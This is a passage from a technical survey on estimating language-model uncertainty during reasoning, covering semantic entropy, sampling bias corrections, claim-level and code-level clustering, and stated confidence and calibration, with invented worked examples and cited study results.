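With 20 checkpoints and 16 samples at each, the pool has 320 answers and 51,040 possible pairs. Comparing each answer with only one representative of each cluster takes at most 2,560 comparisons if there are eight clusters, and merging identical strings first reduces the number further. Shuffling the pool keeps the earliest answers from always becoming the representatives. While the model is still running, later answers don't exist yet, so each new answer has to join an existing cluster or start a new one.

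Suppose a researcher samples ten answers to the BSkyB question at each of three checkpoints, with these invented results:

| | 1998 | 1999 | 1997 | 2001 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.28 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

At the first checkpoint,

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28

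In this trajectory, the model moves steadily towards 1998. Suppose that three of the seven matching answers at the second checkpoint give the full date, and the matcher puts them in a separate cluster. The counts become 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the entropy returns to 1.28. The model then appears to have made no progress since the first checkpoint, and the probability of 1998 appears to be 0.4 instead of 0.7.

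Splitting a cluster increases entropy by the cluster's probability multiplied by the entropy of the split, which here is 0.7 × 0.68 = 0.48. A wrong split therefore raises entropy more when the cluster is large, as it is when most of the model's answers agree. If the nine matching answers at the third checkpoint were split into five and four, the entropy would be 0.94 instead of 0.33. Wrong merges lower entropy. Combining 1999 with 1997 at the first checkpoint would reduce it from 1.28 to 0.94.

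Pooling makes these errors easier to spot, though it does not prevent them. If early answers give the year and later ones the full date, a strict matcher will put them in separate clusters, and probability will move from one to the other as if the model had changed its answer. Reading one example from each cluster would reveal the mistake, which can't be detected from a series of entropies alone.

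### Small samples and temperature

The entropy of N equally weighted samples cannot exceed ln N, which it reaches when every answer has a different meaning. This limit is 2.30 nats for ten samples and 2.77 for sixteen. A model with fifty equally likely answers has a true entropy of 3.91 nats, so an estimate from ten samples will always be too low. Dividing by ln N gives a score between 0 and 1, but it does not account for answers that were never sampled.

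Estimates below the ceiling are also too low on average, because small samples miss rare answers. McCabe and colleagues compared estimates from ten samples with estimates from 100 samples of the same models. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the mean squared error ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 across models. The typical error was therefore 1.3 to 1.4, about as large as the entropy itself at the first checkpoint in the example. On HotpotQA, whose questions each have one correct answer, the mean squared error ranged from 0.09 to 0.68.

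The usual corrections come from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If f₁ clusters contain only one answer, the estimated coverage of the sample is C = 1 − f₁/N. The Chao–Shen estimator multiplies each cluster's share by C, and then gives more weight to clusters that a sample of this size could easily have missed:

H = −Σ_c [C p(c) ln(C p(c))] / [1 − (1 − C p(c))^N]

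Each checkpoint in the example has one cluster with a single answer, so C is 0.9 throughout. The three entropies rise from 1.28, 0.80 and 0.33 to 1.45, 1.00 and 0.53. McCabe and colleagues improved the coverage estimate by also using the strength of entailment between answers, which reduced the mean squared error on BioASQ to between 0.69 and 0.83. *SENECA* (2026) points out that no estimator of entropy is unbiased in general, so some error will always remain.

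In a trajectory, the bias usually matters most near the start, when the model gives many different answers. Uncorrected entropies therefore tend to understate the fall in uncertainty. The corrections also depend on good clustering, because a matcher that wrongly puts a paraphrase in its own cluster creates false evidence of more unseen answers.

Sampling temperature changes the entropy too. Kuhn and colleagues got the best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, because lower temperatures gave too little variety and higher ones made the answers less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues used 1.0 and found that the details of sampling made little difference to how well their method detected errors. The falling agreement between runs in Sarfati and colleagues' experiments suggests that entropy values are more sensitive to sampling than the ranking is, so every checkpoint needs the same temperature and number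 of samples.

### Confident errors and missing answers

Perfect clustering would still leave two problems. First, all the samples can agree on a wrong answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error, meaning a wrong answer that the model gives both when it always picks the most likely token and in all fifteen random samples. The semantic entropy is then zero. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites that paper as finding that semantic entropy detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.46, compared with 0.88 for other errors. The score is below chance because some right answers have a little entropy and these wrong ones have none. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong.

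Reasoning seems to make wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi ran two sizes of the Qwen3 model, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace using the same weights, and sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 problems. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

where n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number that give the particular wrong answer a. If four of the eight answers are wrong and three of those agree, C = (3 × 2) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. Turning reasoning on raised the average in all ten comparisons of model size and test. For the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The models also produced only 43–65% as many distinct answers on the three tests without answer options.

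Part of this result could have come from the choice of problems, since a reasoning model gets fewer problems wrong, and the ones it still misses may be those with a tempting error. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The result was the same in all nine cases with enough data, although several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

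Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14%, so low entropy after reasoning can still be a good sign on most problems. But when the model is wrong, disagreement among the samples is less likely to reveal it. Althoubi compared complete runs, so the experiment does not show whether wrong answers converge gradually during a trace. If they do, entropy would fall in much the same way on problems the model gets wrong as on those it gets right.

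The second problem is that the right answer may never appear in the samples. Azizi had three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters reword each question five times and answer each version ten times. On TriviaQA, at least one of the fifty answers matched the reference answer for 68–81% of questions. On SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, at least one matched for only 21–37%.

More samples help if the model gives the right answer a modest probability. An answer with a 5% chance will be missing from ten samples 60% of the time, but from fifty samples only 8% of the time. On PopQA, however, Azizi found that neither more samples nor larger models closed the gap, which suggests that the models mostly lacked the knowledge. A 32-billion-parameter model matched the reference on only 37% of SimpleQA questions. These figures also depend on a matching rule, so some apparent gaps may be correct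 answers that the rule failed to recognise.

### Proposed repairs

One group of methods replaces the choice between matching and not matching with a degree of similarity. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, object that semantic entropy treats all disagreements as equally serious. Their cosine dispersion averages the distance between every pair of answers:

CD = Σ_i Σ_j D_ij / N²

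where D_ij is one minus the cosine similarity of answers i and j, with any negative value set to zero. Suppose nine of ten answers are identical and one differs. The semantic entropy is 0.33 however different that answer is. The cosine dispersion is 0.18 × D, so it would be 0.018 for a distance of 0.1 and 0.144 for a distance of 0.8. Giving a full date instead of a year would then barely change the score.

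Zhang and colleagues developed the measure for training models, and showed that it tracks variation in the training updates better than entropy does. That result is not evidence that it predicts errors better. McCabe and colleagues included two graded methods in their test of error detection, and simple estimates of the number of meanings were competitive with them. Graded measures also have a disadvantage for studying trajectories, because without clusters they give no probability for a particular answer that can be tracked from one checkpoint to the next.

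Semantic Energy, by Ma and colleagues, is meant to detect errors when all the samples give the same wrong answer. It keeps the clusters but scores them with the model's logits instead of its probabilities. The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which Ma and colleagues argue is higher on subjects the model has learned well. Their score averages the negative logits of the tokens in a cluster's answers, so lower values mean more confidence.

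On two sets of factual questions and two models, Semantic Energy raised AUROC by 2.8 to 5.9 percentage points over semantic entropy. When all samples for a question fall into one cluster, semantic entropy is always zero, so its AUROC on such questions is 50%. Semantic Energy reached between 59% and 67% on them, which is better than chance but leaves most of the problem unsolved. The method also needs access to the logits. Adding the same constant to every logit would change the energy without changing any of the model's probabilities, so a threshold chosen for one model may not work for another.

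Conformal methods return a set of answers instead of a score. Azizi orders the clusters from largest to smallest. On questions with known answers, the method records the total share of the clusters ranked above the right one, and uses these totals to choose a threshold at which the set should include the right answer 90% of the time. For a new question, it keeps each cluster if the clusters ranked above it have a total share no greater than the threshold. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a threshold of 0.75, it would keep the first two. Azizi also adjusts the threshold for each question's uncertainty, but this hardly changed the size of the sets.

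The 90% target usually could not be met, because a set built from sampled answers cannot contain the right answer if no sample gave it. For Qwen3-8B, coverage (the share of questions whose set contained the right answer) was 81% on TriviaQA and 37% on SimpleQA, exactly the shares of questions on which at least one sample was right. Azizi trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the right answer would appear among the samples. Coverage averaged 74% on the questions the classifier selected, compared with 65% overall. Another version, which could decline to answer, reached 92% when justified refusals were counted as successes, but it declined 46% of questions, and only 57% of those refusals were justified.

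A conformal threshold is also valid only for data similar to the data used to set it. Answers from early checkpoints are more spread out than final answers, so constructing answer sets along a trajectory would require a separate threshold for each checkpoint.

### Semantic entropy over successive rounds of reasoning

*Adaptive Termination for Multi-round Parallel Reasoning* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured semantic entropy repeatedly while two reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, worked on problems, mostly in mathematics. In each round the model answered the problem two, four or eight times in parallel. From the second round on, the prompt included all the answers from the previous round. The procedure stopped as soon as the entropy fell below its value in the first round, or after eight rounds.

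More than 70% of runs stopped at the second round, the earliest the rule allowed. The larger model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 52.9% to 66.3% with eight parallel answers and a random choice among them. A majority vote over the eight answers achieved much of this gain without another round, reaching 65.8%. Combining the vote with the stopping rule gave 69.2%.

On one problem, Xu and colleagues let the smaller model continue past the stopping point. One of its eight answers was right in the first round and three were right in the second, when accuracy peaked and the rule would have ended the run. By the seventh round none was right, although the entropy had fallen from 63.04 to 0.14. The researchers call this semantic entropy collapse.

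An entropy of 63 is impossible on the scale used so far, where the maximum for eight answers is 2.08. Xu and colleagues used an earlier formula from Kuhn and colleagues, which averages the negative logarithms of the cluster probabilities without first scaling those probabilities to sum to one. They also included only the probability of the answer text, not the reasoning before it, so the cluster probabilities can add up to more than one and the result is sometimes negative. Longer texts have lower probabilities, and the model's responses had become much shorter by the seventh round, so shorter text could explain part of the fall from 63.04 to 0.14. But the number of clusters also tended to decline, so the answers did become more alike.

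The rounds also differ from checkpoints in a single trace. After the first round, the prompt includes the model's earlier answers, and the model may repeat a wrong answer because it appears there several times. Continuations from one prefix are generated separately, so they can't agree on a wrong answer by copying one another, but they can still inherit an error from the prefix.

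## Measuring confidence when the answer is long or not unique

Grouping whole answers by meaning works for a name, a date or a number, because two samples either give the same one or they don't. But two samples of a biography usually agree on some claims and differ on others. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write biographies and short factual texts with about 25 claims each. If each claim in one biography has an independent 90% chance of following from another sample, the chance that all 25 do is 0.9²⁵, or 7%. Nearly every sample then forms its own cluster, and the semantic entropy is close to its maximum even if the model is unsure about only a few details.

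Clustering tends to fail the other way on programs, because entailment models put code that does different things into one cluster. On questions with several right answers, correct clusters can still mislead, since a model may spread its samples over those answers. *IUQ* (2026) reports that methods based on token probabilities become less effective as the text gets longer.

### Scoring each claim separately

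The obvious repair is to regenerate each sentence several times from the text before it and compare the versions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the new sentences often cover different subjects, such as a person's family in one and their profession in the next. The spread then shows that the model could have put its facts in another order, which says little about whether it is sure of them. Their procedure uses questions to keep the subject fixed:

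1. A language model splits the text into factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes questions that the claim would answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times.
4. The three answers and the original claim go into clusters, which give a semantic entropy for the question.
5. The average over a claim's questions is the claim's uncertainty.

Suppose a model writes about a fictional chemist, Ellen Marsh, and says she was born in Leeds, studied in Paris and won a society's medal in 1962. The third claim raises two questions, whether she won the medal and whether she won it in 1962.

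| Question | Original claim and three new answers | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Marsh born? | Leeds, Leeds, Leeds, Leeds | 0 |
| Where did Marsh study? | Paris, Paris, Paris, Paris | 0 |
| When did Marsh win the medal? | 1962, 1962, 1958, 1964 | 1.04 |
| What did Marsh win in 1962? | medal, medal, medal, fellowship | 0.56 |

The first two claims score 0 and the third scores (1.04 + 0.56) / 2 = 0.80, out of a maximum of 1.39 for four answers, so a reader can see that the medal needs checking. The average over all three claims is 0.27, which doesn't show which claim is uncertain.

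Farquhar and colleagues tested the question-based method on 150 claims that GPT-4 made about 21 people. It separated true claims from false ones better than asking the model whether each claim was true. Bouchard and colleagues later compared it with a simpler method, which samples ten more complete texts and averages how strongly each one supports the claim. On biographies, the simpler method had an AUROC of 0.72–0.79, compared with 0.62–0.65 for the best question-based scores. On scientific and geographical topics, the ranges were 0.67–0.72 and 0.56–0.59. The simpler method also takes only 11 extra model calls for 25 claims, while the question-based method takes 176 with one question per claim and six answers per question.

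Bouchard and colleagues attribute the problem to the questions. One claim in their data was that Katherine Ryan was an actor. She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, and disagreement among them doesn't indicate an error. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one right answer but gives it away. Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims, which are easier to turn into good questions.

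The evidence on which method is better conflicts. In *SeSE*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested two newer models on 7,407 claims. Semantic entropy adapted to long text scored 0.78–0.85, while SelfCheckGPT, which checks a text against resampled ones, scored 0.61–0.65. Their own method, which analyses a graph linking responses to the claims they support, scored slightly higher than both, at 0.81–0.86. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge entailment, whereas Bouchard and colleagues used a small classifier, which may explain part of the difference between their results. Trying both methods on a few hundred labelled claims is a sensible first step for a new task.

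### Following claims through a reasoning trace

These studies all measured finished answers. Applying the same tools at checkpoints is possible in principle, but it is an untested extension. At each checkpoint, the researcher would collect several complete reports, either as forced answers or from continuations, and put the claims from all checkpoints into one list. The confidence in claim c at checkpoint k would be

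p_k(c) = (reports from checkpoint k that support c) / (all reports from checkpoint k)

These shares don't sum to one, because a report can support many claims at once. Also, a report that omits a claim lowers the claim's share as much as a report that contradicts it. Suppose three of ten early reports say that Marsh was born in Leeds and seven don't mention her birthplace, while all ten late reports say Leeds. The share rises from 0.3 to 1, although no report named another town. The model may just have written longer reports later, so the researcher should separately count the reports that support a claim, contradict it, or don't mention it.

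Asking the model a direct question about each claim at every checkpoint avoids the problem of answers that don't mention the claim, but it takes more computation. With 20 checkpoints, 25 claims and three answers per claim, the model has to generate 1,500 forced answers. The questions can also leak information. For example, asking "What did Marsh win in 1962?" at an early checkpoint reveals that she won something that year, which the model may not yet have established in its reasoning.

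*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) comes closest to measuring confidence in individual claims during reasoning. It trains a model to reason in separate claims and state its confidence in each. However, this gives only one confidence value per claim, and tracking how confidence changes requires measuring it repeatedly for the same claim.

### Grouping programs by what they do

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. No procedure can decide this for all programs, so researchers approximate it by comparing outputs on test inputs, as *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) does, or by analysing the code.

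*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) includes an example showing that the wording of programs is a poor guide to whether they behave the same way. The task was to count the passengers older than 60 from 15-character records that give each passenger's age in characters 12 and 13. One model wrote three programs with different loops and variable names, all of which read the right characters. A weaker model wrote three almost identical programs that each read a different wrong part of the record. Grouping by behaviour puts the first three programs in one cluster and the other three in separate clusters. Sharma and David compared the programs' behaviour using symbolic execution, which replaces the input with variables and compares the conditions and results along each path through the code, up to a fixed depth.

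Running the programs is simpler. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, sampled ten programs per task, ran them all on the same ten inputs and put programs with identical outputs in the same cluster. They then measured how far each cluster was from the program that the user would see:

U = Σ_i p_i × d_i

where p_i is the share of programs in cluster i and d_i is the share of inputs on which that cluster's output differs from the shown program's. (Crashes get partial weights.) Suppose seven programs agree with the shown one, counting itself, and three form another cluster. If the two clusters differ on one input in ten, U = 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. If they differ on every input, U = 0.3. The entropy is 0.61 nats in both cases, although in the first case the programs may disagree only about a rare special case. On LiveCodeBench,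 a set of programming problems, this score had an AUROC of 0.81–0.84 across four models.

Some code can't be run safely, for example because it needs a private database. For such cases, *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether two programs would give the same outputs. On Python problems, entropy over the resulting clusters had an AUROC of 0.83–0.86, while clusters from an entailment model gave 0.50–0.53 for four of the five models tested. The AUROC was lower on Java (0.63–0.70) and varied more on SQL queries (0.67–0.84). The judge rarely merged programs that behaved differently, but it wrongly separated 10–18% of Python programs and up to 45% of SQL queries, which makes the model that wrote them look less certain than it is.

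To build a trajectory, a researcher could force the model to write a complete program at each checkpoint, or let continuations finish, and then run all the programs on one fixed set of inputs. The inputs have to stay the same because adding one can split a cluster even when the programs haven't changed. Crashes need their own category. He and colleagues group programs that stop with the same error, so ten hurried programs that all crash the same way would look like confident agreement. The code studies described here did not measure confidence at checkpoints in a reasoning trace, so this method is also untested.

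### Using uncertainty to decide when to rewrite code

In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) tested whether measured uncertainty could be used to decide when a model should rewrite its code. They trained a probe to predict semantic entropy from the activations of three small models, with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. If the probe predicted high entropy after the model wrote a program, the model rewrote it, up to five times. In a comparison condition, the model kept rewriting until the program passed the unit tests.

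| Problems solved | First attempt | Rewriting when uncertain | Rewriting until tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Llama 3B | 39% | 29% | 45% |
| HumanEval, Qwen 3B | 81% | 77% | 87% |
| HumanEval, DeepSeek 1.3B | 61% | 58% | 87% |
| BigCodeBench, Llama 3B | 27% | 24% | 37% |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen 3B | 30% | 26% | 37% |
| BigCodeBench, DeepSeek 1.3B | 18% | 24% | 38% |

Rewriting when uncertain lowered accuracy in five of the six cases. Rakasi and colleagues conclude that the probe often caused correct code to be replaced with a random new attempt that was wrong. The HumanEval results come from only 31 problems, so each of the three drops there represents one to three problems. The gains in the last column are less surprising than they look, because the study also uses unit tests to score programs.

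The study's strongest measure of uncertainty has a similar flaw. It is the share of sampled programs that pass the tests, so it already uses the information it is meant to predict. It correlated with correctness at 0.84, 0.78 and 0.30 in the three models, while the probe's correlations were between 0.20 and 0.48 in absolute value. Rakasi and colleagues also read a probe before the model wrote any code and used it to choose how the model would generate the program. This lowered accuracy in four of six cases.

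### Variety and doubt

A model asked for a prime number below 20 might spread its samples evenly over the eight correct answers. The entropy is then ln 8 = 2.08 nats, although the model may know that all eight are prime. The samples vary because the question has more than one correct answer. If the question were which prime a certain mathematician called her favourite, the same spread would show doubt. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second, which comes from missing knowledge, epistemic. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy does not distinguish between them.

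Sharma and David describe a test that does, which they adapted from earlier work. The researcher asks the question, adds the model's answer to the prompt and asks again. A model that doesn't know tends to be swayed by the answer in the prompt, while a model that knows several right answers should choose much as before. Mutual information measures how much the second answer depends on the first:

I = Σ_a Σ_b p(a, b) × ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

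where p(a, b) is the share of pairs with first answer a and second answer b. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often. If the second answer is still an even split whatever the first one was, I = 0. If the second repeats the first 90% of the time, the four pairs have shares of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and I = 0.37. The entropy of a single answer is 0.69 in both cases.

The prompt has to be neutral for this to work. If it invites a different answer, a model that knows all eight primes will avoid repeating itself, and that dependence would look like doubt. When someone can check individual answers, it is safer to ask whether each sampled answer is valid. He et al. similarly grouped BigCodeBench programs by which conditions of the specification they met instead of by exact output, because correct programs can produce different outputs, and got an AUROC of 0.67.

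Samples can also vary because the question is ambiguous. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) measures this ambiguity by having a model write clarifying questions and computing the entropy over the interpretations they suggest. None of these checks can show that a model is correct on questions of value, which may have no right answer.

Repeating the two-step question at each checkpoint would show whether reasoning makes the model less unsure about which answers are right or only reduces the range of answers it gives. Mutual information could fall while entropy stayed high if the model became sure that several answers were right. Sharma and David applied the test only to finished programs.

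### Confidence that a list is complete

Some tasks ask for every right answer, such as finding all the subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} that add up to 7. The right answers are {2, 5}, {3, 4} and {1, 2, 4}. A model that lists only the first two has a precision (the share of its answers that are right) of 100%, but a recall (the share of right answers it found) of only 67%.

*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) introduces a test made of subset problems like this one and timetabling problems, where the model has to list every schedule without conflicts. The test has 17 levels of difficulty with 100 problems each, and an algorithm enumerated all the solutions. Models listed their solutions and then gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Guan and colleagues compared three pairs of models, each with one that reasons briefly and one that reasons at length, and computed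 the calibration error between confidence and recall.

On timetabling, the calibration error was above 78% for all three models that reasoned briefly. With long reasoning, it was below 10% for OpenAI's o4-mini but still above 56% for the open models. Two of the three pairs compare different models, so training may account for some of the improvement. The third pair is Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off and on. With reasoning on, it found 10% of the valid timetables, with a calibration error of 77%, and 21% of the subsets, with a calibration error of 68%.

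The size of the error depends on whether the model's answer to the confidence question refers to precision or recall. If Qwen3-8B's confidence was always above its recall, the subset figures imply an average confidence of about 90%. Its precision on those problems was 86%, so 90% would be a reasonable confidence that the listed subsets were right. On timetabling, the implied confidence is 87% and the precision is 55%, so the model was overconfident on either reading. A prompt should therefore include separate questions about how likely the listed answers are to be right and what share of all answers the list contains.

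Guan and colleagues also measured confidence partway through reasoning by making the model answer after a set number of rounds of reflection. They recorded its list of solutions and its confidence. With more rounds, recall rose and confidence fell. Falling confidence was therefore a sign of progress, because the model was finding more solutions and its confidence was moving closer to its recall.

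A single list can also understate how many solutions the model can find. Pooling the lists from 32 runs of Qwen3-8B raised recall from 10% to 50% on timetabling and from 21% to 51% on subsets. One could pool lists at each checkpoint and use the corrections for unseen clusters to estimate how many solutions are still missing, though Guan and colleagues did not try this. Invalid solutions would have to be removed first, because each invalid schedule that appeared only once would make the list of valid solutions look less complete than it was. In single timetabling runs, 45% of the solutions Qwen3-8B proposed were invalid.

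## Asking the model for a probability as it reasons

Asking the model how sure it is takes one short reply at each checkpoint instead of many samples. It works for answers of any form and on models whose token probabilities and activations are private. But the reply is hard to interpret, and researchers disagree about whether it becomes more reliable when a model reasons for longer.

### Wording the question

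A researcher who asks for a probability partway through a trace has to specify whether it concerns the model's current answer or its eventual one. On Wang and Zhu's alternating sum, the current answer at the 10% checkpoint was wrong but the continuations from there were right, so an ideal reply would be about 0% for the current answer and close to 100% for eventual success. The researcher can measure confidence in the current answer by forcing an answer and asking about it. For eventual success, the prompt should mention that the model can go on reasoning.

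The model can reply with a number or a phrase. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the range from 0 to 1. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scale. A rise from 0.91 to 0.99 doesn't show up on such a scale, and models often use only a small part of it. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose one of two categories, centred on 85% and 95%, for more than 80% of its answers.

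If token probabilities are available, the researcher can detect smaller changes by averaging over all the numbers the model might have given. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, asked for a score from 0 to 10 and computed

expected confidence = Σ_c (c / 10) × P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of the score c. Suppose a model gives 9 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.1. The expected confidence is 0.83. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 at the next checkpoint, it falls to 0.76, although the likeliest reply is still 9.

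Small changes in wording seem to have little effect on how a model ranks its answers by confidence. *Look It Up* (2025) put two equivalent requests to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 questions, and the resulting numbers correlated at 0.84–0.88. But one wording could still produce consistently higher numbers, because a constant shift doesn't affect a correlation. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the tone of a prompt can raise stated confidence and weaken its link to the model's token probabilities. Measuring a trajectory therefore requires asking exactly the same question at every checkpoint.

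A model's stated confidence may also depend on whether the answer is presented as its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presents the same answer either as the model's reply or as part of the user's message, and finds that models are overconfident when the answer appears as their own. Pasting a prefix into a user message, the fallback when a provider forbids prefilling, could therefore change the stated confidence.

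### Asking in a separate branch

A question left in the trace becomes part of the text that the model continues from. If the model replies "60%", it may go on to check work that it would otherwise have left alone, and its next reply may stay near 60% just because the earlier number is there. To avoid this, the researcher can ask in a copy of the trace:

1. Copy the question and the prefix, close the reasoning section and force an answer.
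2. Ask how likely that answer is to be right.
3. Record the reply and discard the copy.
4. Continue the original trace from the prefix, without the question.

The prompt in step 2 should forbid further reasoning, as Kumaran did when asking for confidence after a finished answer. Otherwise the stated probability reflects more reasoning than the prefix contains.

Some evidence supports both effects of leaving the question in. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a finished trace and asked them to find its flaws and rate the answer. The models judged more conservatively when the researchers removed the originally stated confidence, which suggests that the earlier number had influenced them.

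Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, trained small models to state their chance of solving a problem, and varied where the confidence question appeared. Accuracy fell below that of the untrained model when the question came before the reasoning, but rose slightly when it came after the answer. Training also led one model to check its own work in 20% of its responses, up from under 1.5%, and its responses were longest when its confidence was low.

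Jang and colleagues changed the models' weights, so their result doesn't show how much asking for a model's confidence would change its reasoning without that training. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* found no difference in accuracy with and without a confidence request, but it did not test repeated requests within one trace. A direct test would compare continuations from the same prefix with and without the confidence question and the model's reply.

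Yoon and colleagues show that a model's confidence can change while its answer stays the same. After every token of a reasoning trace by a 32-billion-parameter model, they ended the reasoning in a separate branch and collected an answer and a confidence. The answer was always Cleisthenes, which was correct, but the confidence rose when the model recalled that Cleisthenes had created the council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him.

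### Forcing a model to reason for longer

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested whether a model can state a useful confidence without reasoning first. They put together 270 questions with free-text answers: 99 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 26 from the AIME, and 145 mostly factual ones from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and MMLU. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so they removed the options and discarded the 31 of 70 sampled questions that no longer made sense without them.

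Podolak and Verma gave a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 a budget of reasoning tokens. If the model was about to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. When the budget ran out, they cut off the reasoning, and the model gave an answer and its confidence as a percentage.

Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. With 100 to 500 reasoning tokens, the AUROC rose to about 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. On factual questions, more reasoning improved the AUROC without improving accuracy, so better answers can't explain the whole gain in AUROC.

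Podolak and Verma compared this with semantic entropy over ten answers sampled without reasoning, using the most common answer as the model's reply. The ten answers took about 218 tokens per question, so a fair comparison needs a similar reasoning budget.

| | Stated, no reasoning | Stated, with reasoning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per question | 15 | 223 | 218 |
| Accuracy, all questions | 39% | 55% | 37% |
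| AUROC, all questions | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy, factual | 51% | 53% | 47% |
| AUROC, factual | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy, mathematics | 27% | 56% | 25% |
| AUROC, mathematics | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

They conclude that the amount of computation matters more than the method. The factual questions support this, because the two methods' scores were close. In mathematics, semantic entropy scored much higher, and stated confidence needed about 3,500 tokens to match it. The methods also rated different answers, since the model got far more mathematics problems right when it reasoned. Someone who needs correct answers might prefer the reasoning run despite its lower AUROC.

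To find out where the stated confidence comes from, Podolak and Verma gave the traces to another model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the candidate answers in each trace and predicted which one DeepSeek would give. They used the entropy of that prediction as a measure of uncertainty. With 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this entropy detected wrong answers about as well as DeepSeek's stated confidence (AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.85). Podolak and Verma take this as evidence that the stated confidence only summarises alternatives the model has written down, and that the model can't read its uncertainty directly.

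The design probably made the reader look better than it was. The prompt for listing candidates told GPT-4o-mini to include the correct answer. If DeepSeek considered only a wrong answer, the list gained an extra option, which would tend to raise the entropy when DeepSeek was wrong. DeepSeek was also instructed to discuss its confidence as it reasoned, and in one published trace it remarks that its confidence is high. The reader could have relied on such remarks instead of weighing the alternatives. Even with this help, the two measures had a rank correlation of only 0.57. A model whose stated confidence is poor without reasoning might still have an internal signal that it doesn't report but a probe could find.

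AUROC also doesn't measure calibration. Reasoning made the stated confidence useful for ranking answers, but it was still far above the actual success rate. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, it averaged about 95% for right answers and 80% for wrong ones. Since 63% of answers were right, the overall average is 0.63 × 95 + 0.37 × 80 = 89%, which is 26 points too high. The ECE must be at least this large, because underconfidence in one bin can offset overconfidence in another in the overall average but not in the ECE.

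Yoon and colleagues measured both properties in six reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model beat an ordinary model from the same family on ECE, Brier score and AUROC. On TriviaQA, for example, a distilled DeepSeek model had an ECE of 0.04 and its ordinary counterpart had 0.13, though the two models were nearly equally accurate. The published scores for two of the six models are identical on every test, probably because of a copying error, but the other four models show the same pattern.

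They also measured calibration at successive points in the traces. It improved steadily in reasoning models, but in ordinary models it showed no significant trend and sometimes got worse. Calibration also worsened when they removed the passages where a model explored alternatives or corrected itself.

Some of the exceptions came from answer options. On multiple-choice tests, ordinary models tended to state 95% when the answer they had reached was among the options. When it wasn't, they tended to pick the nearest option and state 85%. The missing answer was a sign of a mistake, and lowering their confidence in response raised their AUROC. Free-text questions have no options to check an answer against, so a method's AUROC may be higher on a multiple-choice test than on open-ended tasks.

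### Evidence that more reasoning leads to overconfidence

Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and ECE on average over five sets of questions, although they write in their abstract that it makes models more overconfident. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and ECE fell by 5.5. But on SimpleQA, the only set without answer options, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

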